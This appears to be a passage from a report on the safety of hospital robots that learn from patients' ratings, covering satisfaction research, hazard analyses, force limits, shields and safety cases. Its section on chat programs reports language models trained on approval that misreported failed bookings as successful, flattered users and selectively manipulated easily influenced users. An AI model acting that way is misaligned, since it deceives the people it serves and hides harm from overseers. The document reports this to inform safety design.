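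The evidence that opioids raise scores is mixed. A 2017 research letter in the medical journal JAMA compared hospitals by how much opioid medication they prescribed after surgery. AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* reports that 69.5% of patients in the fifth of hospitals that prescribed least said their pain was always well controlled, compared with 69.1% in the fifth that prescribed most. The result held after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' other illnesses and long-term opioid use.

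Bloom and colleagues reviewed 113 patients who had keyhole hip surgery at one New York institution, 88 before a new limit on opioid prescriptions in October 2018 and 25 after it. The average prescription fell by 56.5%, from the equivalent of about 33 oxycodone tablets to about 14. Patients rated how well their pain was controlled on a survey from Press Ganey, a company that many hospitals use. The average rating was 4.78 out of 5 before the change and 4.76 after it.

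The second group had only 25 patients, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the true difference was between a fall of 0.24 points and a rise of 0.20. The scores were also close to the maximum, and only four of the first 88 patients had rated their pain control at 3 or lower.

Leftover tablets could explain the result. *A Review of Federal and Statewide Guidelines and Their Effects on Orthopedics* (Braithwaite, Tarazi and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which 61% of patients had unused opioids after common orthopaedic operations. If the New York surgeons mostly cut tablets that patients would never have taken, the cut did not change patients' pain or give them a reason to change their ratings. That is good news for surgeons who want to prescribe less, but it also means that they could not have learned from the rating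 that they were prescribing too much, since it was about 4.8 whether they prescribed 33 tablets or 14.

Evidence on the other side comes from a children's hospital. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* (Donaldson, Heyming and colleagues, 2021) analysed 15,895 emergency visits, including 786 in which staff gave the child an opioid. Among parents whose child received an opioid, 71.6% said that staff had definitely done everything they could to help with the child's discomfort, compared with 65.5% of other parents. Parents were also more likely to rate the department 9 or 10 out of 10 after an opioid, even when the researchers allowed for pain, diagnosis and urgency. Other painkillers made no significant difference.

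The pattern depended on the child's age. Parents of the youngest children were most satisfied when the child received an opioid, however mild the pain. Parents of 17-year-olds who received an opioid for mild pain were the least satisfied group in the study, perhaps because they feared addiction. A department that followed these ratings would become more cautious about giving opioids to teenagers and less so with the youngest children, and its average score might not show either change.

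Only 29% of the parents who began the questionnaire finished it, and doctors did not give opioids at random, so the link may have another cause. But the study compared individual visits, so it is more relevant to a learning robot than a comparison of whole hospitals. A robot that adjusts its behaviour after each rating would pick up differences between patients that disappear in a hospital's average.

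A doctor can prescribe more because colleagues have told her that it pleases patients, even if it doesn't. A learning robot would be less prone to this mistake because it adjusts its behavior only in response to the ratings it receives.

### Whether satisfied patients do better

A hospital might accept some distortion in a convenient measure if satisfied patients usually recovered better. Most studies find such a link. Doyle and colleagues (2013) reviewed 55 studies of patients' experience and the safety and effectiveness of their care. Trinh and colleagues summarise the results as 77% positive, 22% showing no association and under 1% negative.

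They describe these as percentages of the 55 studies, but that can't be right, because one study would be 1.8%. More likely, the percentages are of separate findings, and one study can contribute several. That count gives the most weight to the studies that tested the most things, and it doesn't show how strong any of the links were.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of almost 52,000 US adults to compare the quarter who were most satisfied with their doctors with the quarter who were least satisfied. The most satisfied made slightly fewer emergency visits, but had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and spent about 9% more on health care. Their risk of dying over the following years was 26% higher (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). The study adjusted for age, income, chronic illness and how healthy people considered themselves.

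Satisfaction may not have caused any of those deaths. Frailty is an obvious candidate for a confounder, a third factor that affects both of the things researchers are comparing. Frail people see their doctors often and may come to value them more, and they are also more likely to die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of 1,000 frail patients are very satisfied and 10% of them die whether satisfied or not. Among 1,000 robust patients, 30% are very satisfied and 2% die whether satisfied or not.

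- Very satisfied: 600 frail and 300 robust patients, with 60 + 6 = 66 deaths among 900, or 7.3%
- Less satisfied: 400 frail and 700 robust patients, with 40 + 14 = 54 deaths among 1,100, or 4.9%

Very satisfied patients die one and a half times as often, although satisfaction has no effect on anyone. Comparing frail patients only with other frail patients would remove the difference, and statistical adjustment aims to do the same. But researchers can adjust only for what somebody recorded. If two people with the same diagnoses differ in how ill they are, some confounding remains.

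Confounding can also link higher satisfaction to better results. *Elements of patient satisfaction* (Goodrich and Lazenby, 2022) reviewed 30 studies and found that satisfaction varied with patients' age, health, education and insurance. Seven of the studies found older patients more satisfied, and two found them less satisfied. A hospital in a wealthy area could have happier patients and better results without either causing the other. Results can affect satisfaction too, since a patient who gets an infection after surgery has good reason to be less satisfied.

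Satisfaction may also be linked to one outcome but not another. In one study that Goodrich and Lazenby reviewed, hospitals with more satisfied patients had lower death rates, but satisfaction had no significant relationship with complications, readmissions or measures of safety. Those last three outcomes matter most for robots, because a robot is more likely to bruise a patient or let her fall than to affect a hospital's death rate.

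Trinh and colleagues explain that this debate has lasted so long because nobody can ethically assign patients to be satisfied or dissatisfied, so studies can show only that satisfaction and outcomes are correlated. Even a perfect correlational study would not show what happens when a hospital tries to raise satisfaction. Good nursing may make patients both happier and safer, but a hospital could also raise its scores by serving better food, without making patients safer.

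Robots make this easier to study because a hospital can randomly assign a robot's behaviour, which it cannot do with patients' satisfaction. If a robot walks a randomly chosen half of its patients at a slow pace and the other half at a medium pace, the two groups should be equally frail on average. The hospital could then compare the groups' ratings and falls to see whether the pace that patients rate higher is also safer.

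### Chat programs trained on users' approval

Chat programs are a closer parallel to learning robots than hospitals are, because a learning algorithm responds to the ratings, with no manager or doctor in between. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated what might happen if companies trained chat programs directly on users' approval. The chat programs were small language models of the time, and other language models played the users.

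The simulated users rated conversations that included therapy-style support and help with booking travel. In the booking task, programs learned to report success when a booking had failed, because users who believed the report gave good ratings. In the therapy task, the programs learned to encourage some users' harmful habits, including drug use.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users easy to influence. The program learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while it behaved properly with almost everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training or having another model filter out bad replies helped in some tasks, but in others the program learned subtler forms of manipulation.

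This experiment showed that training on approval can produce such behaviour. It did not measure how often this would happen with real people, because the researchers had decided in advance which users would reward manipulation. Real users may notice a failed booking when they arrive at the airport, but by then they have usually given their rating.

A milder version happened in public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

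OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account cannot show how much of the problem came from users' ratings.

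OpenAI's checks before release are just as relevant to hospitals. The standard tests looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test specifically for flattery. It released the model and later called that the wrong decision. It had given more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' unease, and those users were the same kind of people whose ratings had helped to train the model.

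In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how agreeable answers from a chat program affect people. They ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the program. Those who received agreeable answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and trusted the program more. The participants were not patients and the harm was social, but the researchers assigned answers at random, so confounding is a much less likely explanation than in the studies of hospital satisfaction.

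### From hospital pay and chat programs to the bedside

The hospital record does not establish that paying for satisfaction harmed patients. Its clearest lesson for robots is that a satisfaction score for a whole stay is hard to attribute to any one part of it. CMS ruled out using HCAHPS to compare individual doctors or nurses, because patients answer about the whole stay and few hospitals have enough surveys for each one. It would accept comparisons between wards only if every patient had spent the entire stay on one ward, each ward had about 300 completed surveys, and the hospital had adjusted for differences between patients. A robot that learned from an end-of-stay survey would be attributing the answers to single movements, a much finer division than the one CMS rejected for nurses.

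A rating given right after the robot acts avoids part of this problem, but it still depends on which patients the robot visits. For example, keeping Florence among younger, more mobile patients, as was suggested, could change the ratings.

Under the 2016 change, CMS stopped paying for pain scores but continued to collect and publish them. A hospital could follow a similar model by asking patients to rate a robot and having staff read the answers, without letting the robot learn from them. The ratings would still help staff find problems, and the robot would not be trained to raise its own ratings.

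The evidence from chatbots applies most directly to robots that talk. Language models already power some of these, such as the talking head in the Dutch pilot, and patients can ask them questions that affect their safety. A patient who is unsteady on her feet might ask whether she can walk to the toilet alone. "You're doing so well, I'm sure you can" would probably earn a better rating than "Please wait for a nurse", especially at night when nurses are slow to come. She would rate the answer before she stood up, so her rating would not reflect whether she fell.

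If the robot learned to give the encouraging answer only to patients who welcomed it, the hospital might not notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of patients receive that answer and their risk of a fall rises from 5% to 25%. The overall rate would rise from 5% to 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 25% = 5.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance on a single ward. Patients who are confused, lonely or eager to go home may be as easy to influence as the simulated users were, and they are among the most likely to fall.

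The danger is smaller on a ward in some ways. A hospital robot receives far fewer ratings than ChatGPT does, so it would learn such habits more slowly, unless its maker pools ratings from many hospitals. Nurses may also overhear a bad answer from the robot, unlike one given in a private chat on a phone.

A robot that only moves patients cannot flatter them, but it could still learn to treat some differently from others. If it adjusts its pace to each person's feedback, it will slow down for a patient who complains about a fast walk, but it will get no signal to slow down for one who always gives five stars out of politeness or because she doesn't understand the question.

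## Finding the hazards and limiting what the robot may learn

A hospital can look for problems like these before a robot starts working with patients. In a hazard analysis, people go through everything the robot is meant to do, imagine each step going wrong, and work out who could get hurt and what would prevent it. Researchers in York and Toulouse have published analyses of robots that hold or lift people. Neither analysis covered ratings that a robot learns from, but engineers could apply the same methods to them.

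### A robot that supports patients during a mammogram

MammoBot, a research prototype at the University of York, has two arms that support people who cannot hold the positions a mammogram requires. Staff cannot hold the patient because of the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) looked for hazards while the design could still change. The team had tried the arms with a 50-kilogram mannequin and one of its own members.

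They first drew a flow chart of the examination, with eight stages from switching on the robot to releasing the patient, and checks such as "Patient OK?" in between. Radiographers and radiologists explained how screening works, roboticists explained what the arms could do, and people with limited mobility and a spinal injuries charity described what patients find difficult. Computer scientists and lawyers joined for the first hazard analysis, which used a method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design):

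1. Take one box from the flow chart, such as "perform arm positioning".
2. Apply five guide words to it. The step might not happen (omission), happen when it shouldn't (commission), happen early or late, or happen with a wrong value, such as too much force.
3. For each plausible deviation, write down its causes, its effects, the protection that already exists and any change the design needs.
4. Grade the hazard as high, medium, low or an annoyance.

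In the second method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts describe the system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They ask when a command would be unsafe because it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or too long or short, then why that might happen and what rule would prevent the harm. Stefanakos and colleagues applied STPA only to people's actions and listed 35 unsafe ones by radiographers or patients. For example, a frightened patient may not tell anyone that she is uncomfortable, so the robot needs a stop signal that takes little effort to give.

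Combining "perform arm positioning" with the deviation "early" gives the hazard of a robot that moves before the checks are complete, perhaps while the software is still working out the patient's posture. The team graded this hazard as high and recommended keeping the motors off until the patient is ready, her posture is valid and the operator has agreed. To address this, the final requirements make the robot wait for a minimum period after any change of posture, and repeat all its checks after an interruption or unexpected movement. A safety program that nobody can bypass enforces the checks. Another rule keeps the X-ray locked until four conditions hold at once, including the patient's assent. The researchers describe this rule as restricting the arms too, but its wording mentions only the X-ray. Someone should correct the wording before programming the rule.

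Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread states rather than broken parts. This is plausible, but their methods made them likely to reach that conclusion. Two of SHARD's five guide words concern timing, and an analysis of people's actions cannot find a broken part. In the SHARD table, 9 of the 33 hazards graded high involve something happening early or late, and another 9 involve wrong values, often from calibration or configuration errors.

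The table also shows that acting early is usually worse than acting late. The team graded early action as high in 7 of 12 cases and late action in only 2 of 14. Those two late cases were a robot that notices a fault too late and one that responds too slowly to a request to stop. These grades are judgements about a procedure on paper, and the researchers treat them as a starting point for testing.

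### An earlier robot that helps patients stand and walk

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes the hazard analysis of MIRAS, a motorised walker with a moving handlebar that helps people in elderly care stand up, walk and sit down. HAZOP-UML combines HAZOP, the older industrial method from which SHARD grew, with UML, a standard set of diagrams for describing software. The analyst applies guide words to the conditions that each task requires and to every message between person and robot, such as a push on the handles.

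One condition for helping a patient stand is that the robot's battery has enough charge to raise her and help her sit down again. Combining this condition with the word "no" gives the hazard of a robot that starts lifting with too little charge. It stops partway and she may fall, most probably back onto her seat. The recommendation was to calculate the most electricity the task could need and assume the lowest charge consistent with the battery reading.

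For MIRAS, the analyst considered 993 deviations from task conditions and messages and made recommendations for 157 of them, which took less than half a month's work. The full analysis found 16 hazards, whereas a workshop using a simpler method had found six. The workshop had missed, for instance, a robot that keeps moving after it detects a problem. The longer list may still be incomplete, as Guiochet accepts that no method finds every hazard.

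A single analyst did most of this work and experts checked it afterwards, while the MammoBot team involved clinicians throughout. Guiochet's approach needs less of the experts' time, but an analyst working alone could miss hazards that everyone on a ward knows about. The nurses who tested Florence in Singapore, for example, knew that colleagues come out of cubicles quickly with their hands full.

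MIRAS was also designed to learn a profile of its user. One recommendation was for a human operator to validate the standing-up profile, because a bad one could unbalance the patient or catch her clothes. The same rule would suit a robot that learns from ratings, since someone would have to approve its new behaviour before it was adopted. These checks would take staff time, and they would add little protection if the operator approved profiles without watching the robot use them.

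### When the rating itself goes wrong

MammoBot's "Patient OK?" check is the closest thing to a rating in either analysis. The team graded three errors in this check as high: failing to check, recording that the patient is fine when she isn't, and recording that she is fine before she has had time to respond.

A rating can fail in all these ways. It can also come from the wrong person, or the software can credit it to the wrong action. SHARD has no separate guide word for either failure, though HAZOP-UML covers messages that go to the wrong recipient. The following table illustrates both methods with an imagined robot that helps patients out of a chair. It does not come from a published analysis.

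| What goes wrong with the rating | Possible harm | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | A drowsy patient says nothing about a painful grip. The software counts silence as approval and keeps using the grip. | Store silence as "no rating", learn nothing from it, and have a nurse check the patient. |
| It is wrong | A patient praises a full lift because it is easy. The robot does more of the work and she loses strength. | Have a therapist set the amount of help and check it with strength tests. |
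| It is late | A patient gives a fast pull five stars, then reports a sore shoulder the next day. The robot has already pulled others the same way. | Delay the change until staff have asked her again. |
| The software credits it to the wrong action | A patient says "ouch" about a strap just as the robot pauses. It learns to pause less and leaves the strap tight. | Ask what hurt. If nobody can tell, alert staff but do not learn from it. |
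| The wrong person gives it | A visitor taps "faster" on the screen, and the robot pulls a frail patient up too quickly. | Confirm who is rating, and accept changes only from the patient or named staff. |

These safeguards slow the robot's learning. Waiting a day for a second answer loses the ratings of patients who have gone home, and a patient in pain may not want another question. Software could instead estimate which action caused a complaint. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) addresses a version of this problem, in which a learner must work out an unknown definition of safety from sparse feedback. At the bedside, staff would still need force recordings or video to check the software's estimate.

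Requests to stop need different treatment from ratings. The robot should obey every request immediately, and MammoBot's requirements include a priority channel for these requests that works even if the screen fails. But the robot should not automatically learn from them, because people stop robots for many reasons. In the Canadian trial with children, for example, operators paused the robot when something else had distracted the child.

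A robot can also influence the person who rates it. In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) applied guide words to ethical hazards, taking as their example a humanoid robot that offers a video call when it detects that someone may be lonely. They imagined the robot's prompts making a user doubt her own feelings. The five participants were the researchers, so the exercise cannot show how often this would happen. It does suggest fixing the wording of the question a learning robot asks to get its ratings, because a robot that could change the wording might learn that a leading question, such as "That was comfortable, wasn't it?", earns better ratings.

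### Fixed limits on force, speed and distance

No analysis will anticipate every bad rating, so designers also need to limit the damage one can do. The simplest way is to put a limit between the learning software and the motors:

force applied = the smaller of the force the software chooses and the fixed limit

Suppose patients prefer a firm pull, and their ratings raise the robot's chosen force from 40 to 90 newtons. If the limit is 60, the robot will pull with 60 every time, because patients keep rating firmer pulls higher. The limit therefore has to be safe for constant use, not just for an occasional strong pull.

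Several MammoBot requirements follow this principle. Fine adjustments must stay within preset boundaries, and a patient's stored preferences can affect her comfort but cannot override a safety rule. The limits on force and speed do change during use, for example when the patient moves or the software is unsure of her posture. A sensible rule for a learning robot would allow software to tighten a limit but only authorised staff to loosen it.

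Fixed limits are harder to choose for a robot that has to hold someone. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people, covers force limits, speed monitoring and separation distances. Stefanakos and colleagues argue that the specification is not specific enough for MammoBot, which could not support a patient if it kept its distance or stopped at the first touch. Their tests indicated that its arms need to carry between 8 and 14 kilograms, depending on the patient's weight and how much support she needs. A limit suited to the lightest load would leave other patients without enough support, so staff would have to set the limit for each patient, and they could make mistakes.

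A robot can also harm a patient without exceeding these limits. A strap can damage the skin over an hour even if its force stays below the limit, and a robot can lift gently but do work that the patient needed to do herself.

### Shields that look ahead

A fixed limit restricts only the present movement, while a shield can also take account of where that movement would lead. *Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield as a system that enforces safety rules while the robot learns and while it works, interfering as little as possible. According to Utrecht University's *Lecture 4*, designers build one from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the robot's surroundings. The shield either gives the robot a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the action it has chosen.

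Suppose a patient can walk 30 metres before she has to sit down, and the next chair is 40 metres away. The first few steps would be harmless, so a limit on speed or force would allow the walk. A shield that looks far enough ahead would stop the robot from choosing this walk, even if patients had rated long walks highly, but only if its model contains the distance she can walk now. If she managed 50 metres yesterday and nobody has updated the figure, the shield will allow the walk.

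Shields also have drawbacks. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out that they need a lot of computation because they have to run while the robot is working. Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that formal methods usually restrict a robot too much because they assume an adversarial environment. A shield that assumed someone might step out of every doorway could keep a delivery robot out of a busy corridor.

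Marta and colleagues propose using people's sense of safety to decide how strict the shield is. The robot trains under one version of the shield, people watch and rate examples of its behaviour, and the software adjusts the shield before the next round of training. Pek, one of the researchers, describes ratings from "very unsafe" to "very safe" in a 2022 lecture, *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*. For a robot that moves among people, the ratings determine the minimum distance it must keep.

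The software converts the ratings into distances and combines them with its earlier estimate:

new estimate = (m/s + n × x/v) / (1/s + n/v)

Here m is the earlier estimate and s is its variance, a measure of how uncertain it is. x is the average of the n new ratings, and v is their variance. Suppose the robot starts with a distance of 1 metre and a variance of 0.04, and nine people's ratings average 0.7 metres with a variance of 0.09. The new distance is (25 + 70)/(25 + 100) = 0.76 metres. With 90 ratings that have the same average and variance, it would be about 0.71 metres.

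A shield that sets the robot's minimum distance only from people's ratings will let it come too close if the robot needs 0.9 metres to stop and the raters feel safe with less. Further ratings will then increase the software's confidence in the wrong distance. The raters may feel safe because they have never seen the robot brake. Linard (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguishes perceived safety from objective safety, and a shield built only from ratings enforces perceived safety.

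The published tests don't rule out this weakness. In a simulated landing task, Pek reports that the estimate still settled when up to 50% of the feedback was random, though it took longer. Marta and colleagues also ran two user studies with the robot that moves among people, and participants perceived its learned behaviour as safe. These results are evidence that the method can handle random error, but they don't show that it can handle a mistaken belief shared by most raters.

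A hospital could keep most of the benefit of learning from ratings by having the robot use the larger of two distances: the one people prefer, or the measured stopping distance plus a margin. Ratings could then keep the robot farther away but never bring it closer than that safety minimum. Nervous patients' ratings might still keep it too far away to hand anyone a cup.

Corrections can also become permanent shields, which block the robot from taking certain actions. Pek describes a simulated delivery robot that got stuck on carpets. A non-expert suggested that it never drive onto one, and once a shield blocked those moves, the deliveries succeeded. But Pek warns that incorrect feedback may produce solutions that do not carry over to other situations. On a ward, a nurse might ban the robot from passing a bed because of a trailing cable. Unless the ban expires, patients beyond that bed could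 go without deliveries long after someone has moved the cable.

### What patients may teach the robot

Designers can avoid many of these problems by deciding in advance which settings patients' ratings may change. For the robot that helps people stand, the division could look like this:

- **Patients may teach** the robot's choice of words, how much warning it gives before it moves, and its pace within a range that staff have approved.
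- **Patients may not teach** the greatest force, the minimum distance from people, how much help an exercise gives, or when the robot must stop and call a nurse.

If a patient says that the force hurts, the robot should stop and a therapist should find out why, but the patient's rating should not change the limit for the next patient. Staff should not have unlimited control over the second group either. A therapist is well placed to set how much the robot helps in an exercise, but stopping distance should be based on measurements.

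Patients' preferences can affect their safety, so even the permitted choices need testing. A patient who prefers a quiet voice may miss a warning, and one who prefers a slow rise spends longer half standing. Two settings that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Five speeds, four handle heights and three lengths of warning already make 60 combinations to check.

The main drawback of limiting the robot to approved options is that it cannot discover a good solution its designers left out. If a patient with an unusual shoulder needs a handle position that nobody approved, her low ratings will only move the robot from one unsuitable position to another. Staff would have to notice that she dislikes every option and ask for a new one.

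### Rewards from measurements

For goals that patients should not set, a designer can base the reward on measurements instead of opinions. Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues did this for a simulated delivery robot in *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*. Their software, SafeDQN, learned to avoid severely ill patients so that the robot would not get in the way of their treatment.

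Emergency staff had told the researchers that severely ill patients usually need more people around them, and the researchers also expected those people to move faster. SafeDQN therefore estimates severity from video:

severity = average speed of movement × largest number of people in view / (1 + number of patients in the department)

In a department with nine patients, six people moving at 0.5 on the software's speed scale would give 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.30. Two people moving at 0.2 would give 0.04.

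The researchers trained SafeDQN on maps divided into squares, using 689 video clips, many from medical television programmes, in place of what the robot would see. The robot earned 1 point for reaching its destination. It lost 0.04 points for an ordinary step, 0.15 for a step near a less ill patient, and 0.30 for a step near a severely ill one. The extra penalty for passing a severely ill patient was therefore 0.26 points, equal to six and a half ordinary steps. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the robot should take at most six extra steps to avoid the patient. This reward only discourages the robot from disturbing severely ill patients, whereas a shield could forbid it.

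Taylor and colleagues compared SafeDQN with A* and Dijkstra's algorithm, two standard ways of finding short routes, in eight tests that combined four maps with two ways of measuring movement. Overall, SafeDQN incurred significantly fewer penalties for passing severely ill patients. Most of the benefit came from one test, in which it averaged 0.3 penalties per run, compared with 1.0 for A* and 1.5 for Dijkstra's algorithm. In the other seven, the averages differed by 0.2 at most. In one of these, SafeDQN took 17.2 steps on average, compared with 11.2 for A*, and incurred slightly more penalties.

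SafeDQN also had shorter average paths than both standard methods in six of the eight tests. This is odd because Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route, so no method should find a shorter one for the same journey. The researchers do not explain the difference, which is a reason to be cautious about their claim that SafeDQN is more efficient.

SafeDQN protected severely ill patients partly by disturbing less severely ill patients more often. In the test with the largest benefit, it averaged 1.4 penalties for passing these patients, while the standard methods averaged 0.2 or less. This happened because the reward penalized disturbing them half as much as disturbing severely ill patients.

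Using measurements keeps politeness and gratitude from affecting the reward, but the measurements can still be poor evidence of what matters. The researchers sorted their clips into severe and less severe cases by counting the people in them, and did not check the results against diagnoses. A patient deteriorating quietly with one nurse beside her would be rated less severe than a patient with a minor injury and a crowd of students. The method also needs cameras, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge would be difficult to use in a real department because of blocked views and privacy concerns. They planned to try SafeDQN next on a physical robot that delivers supplies to medical students during training, where a wrong estimate would interrupt only an exercise.

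## Showing that a robot which keeps learning is safe enough

Fixed limits and shields reduce the harm that a bad rating can do, but a hospital still has to decide whether the robot is safe enough to use, and decide again after it has learned. Safety engineers justify such a decision with an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated place. The argument starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until there is evidence for each, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can find the step she disagrees with.

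None of the published cases cited here covers a hospital robot that learns from ratings, so the example below is invented.

### A short case for a robot that helps patients stand

Suppose patients may teach the robot only its pace, its warnings and its choice of words, within approved ranges. The top claim could be:

*On this ward, while it learns from patients' ratings, the robot injures no more patients per 1,000 transfers than nurses do without it.*

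The claim is comparative because no way of helping frail people to stand is free of risk. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, list the performance of an existing system as one possible basis for setting an acceptable level of risk. The claim is also limited to a named place because, as Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a system's reliability depends on how people will use it, which engineers call its operational profile. If the ward starts to admit stroke patients, someone has to revise the safety case, because evidence from patients with new hips does not cover them.

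Four narrower claims would support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The raters are fit for what the robot learns from them | Repeat ratings, and comparisons of ratings with video | Patients praise a hurried lift out of politeness |
| Learning stays within safe limits | Tests of every permitted combination of settings, with mannequins of different weights | Staff set a limit that is too fast for the frailest patient |
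| Staff will notice harm | Incident reports, force recordings and a check of each patient the next day | A bruise appears after the patient has gone home |
| Staff can safely return the robot to an earlier version | Stored copies of each version, and practice runs of the switch | The switch happens while a patient is half standing |

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes requiring more evidence the more immediate and irreversible an action is. The robot can rephrase a badly worded sentence, but a patient may fall if the robot starts pulling too early. The hospital should therefore ask for much stronger evidence for claims about pace than for claims about wording.

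The weakest part of the argument is the claim that staff will notice harm. Staff will go back to an earlier version only after they notice a problem with the current one, and they may not discover that a limit is too loose until the robot has hurt somebody. They also rely partly on patients to report harm, and these are the same patients who rate the robot. A patient who is too polite to mark the robot down for pulling hard may also be too polite to mention her sore shoulder, so the ratings and the reports can easily miss the same harm.

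### What the published cases cover

AMLAS, the University of York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, divides the work of making a safety case into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians and reports that the full process produces 34 items of evidence.

The guidance is mainly for software that engineers train once, before use, on examples that people have labelled. Labels, like ratings, depend on people's judgement, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that this judgement is prone to both systematic and random errors. They cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when its labels came from three specialists who had resolved their disagreements than when they came from a majority vote of the same three. Nurses could resolve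 disagreements in this way by reviewing a video of a transfer together, but patients could not, because only one of them felt the transfer.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers check how people produced the labels, for instance by requiring three people to agree, have experts review a random sample, and draw on different sources so that a systematic error in one does not affect all the data. Requiring agreement would do little about an error that all the patients on a ward share, so the other two suggestions are more useful for ratings. Hawkins and colleagues also ask for balanced data, citing software for detecting kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. A robot that learns mostly from alert patients who can reach its screen similarly has too little data from other patients.

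*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, which the original method does not directly fit. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, replaces fixed sets of data with plans for training and testing. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the system. Testers must check more than the reward the system earns. After deployment, engineers log each failure with the full sequence of events that led to it.

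They illustrated the method with a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal, limit its time in eight unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle:

| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random verification trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
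| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started in a difficult place. For the standing-up robot, equivalent tests would use the heaviest mannequin, the weakest simulated legs and a patient who lets go halfway.

Even for the requirements that were passed, the evidence is weaker than it looks. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate between about 57% and 63%. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, and an average of 15.9 steps does not show that every mission stayed within 20. The published formulas also contain two errors. The penalties carry a minus sign and the formula then subtracts them, so as printed it rewards the vehicle for a collision. The formal check on reaching the goal uses the code number for hitting the obstacle.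 The results suggest that these errors are only in the write-up, but a hospital would want someone independent to read its own safety case closely enough to catch such errors.

In this example, training ended before verification began. A robot that keeps learning on the ward will treat patients using policies that did not exist when it was verified.

A published safety case for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and adjusts her insulin, stops at the same point. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) start from the claim that the learning controller is safe and effective, then argue separately about the software that predicts glucose and the software that chooses the dose. They mark each point where the case should be filled in for one patient or for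 a whole population, because people differ in how strongly they respond to insulin. Marking the case this way would also suit a robot that adapts to individuals.

The researchers' requirements for the artificial pancreas also include fixed limits and a safe way to stop. The pump must stop dosing after a maximum amount, suspend dosing when measured or predicted glucose is too low, and interrupt treatment safely if it can no longer guarantee trustworthy control. But the researchers did not develop the claim about deployment, because it would involve checks during use that were outside their scope. Those checks make up most of the safety case for a robot that keeps learning. The artificial pancreas also has the advantage of a sensor that measures what it is trying to control, whereas no sensor on a robot measures whether a patient's shoulder hurts.

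Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, come closest to addressing the danger of bad teaching. They describe a robot arm in a laboratory in Italy that sorts objects on a conveyor belt and learns from its operator's gestures as they work. They list poor training during operation as a hazard, because an arm that misjudges an object may move unexpectedly and hit the operator. Their method searches a simulator for conditions that make a safety claim fail. In one search, raising the belt's speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second caused the arm to break its safety distance. However, that search involved a camera system rather than an operator's mistakes.

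### Why evidence about rare harm may never accumulate

Suppose the robot injures one patient in every 500 sessions, and raters report half of these injuries. A report then arrives on average once in 1,000 sessions. The chance of at least one report in n sessions is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about 3,000 sessions. A ward with 20 transfers a day would take five months to reach that number, and by then the robot would have injured about six people.

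Now suppose the policy changes every 1,000 sessions, so no version reaches 3,000. An equally harmful version would then have a 37% chance of being replaced before it produced a single report.

If a hospital pools the results from three versions of a robot and finds no harm, harm was probably uncommon on average across those versions. This doesn't show that the fourth version is safe, because it may have learned something the others had not. Pooling sessions across hospitals works better, but only if every robot runs the same version rather than adapting to its own ward. Ten hospitals could then supply 300 sessions each.

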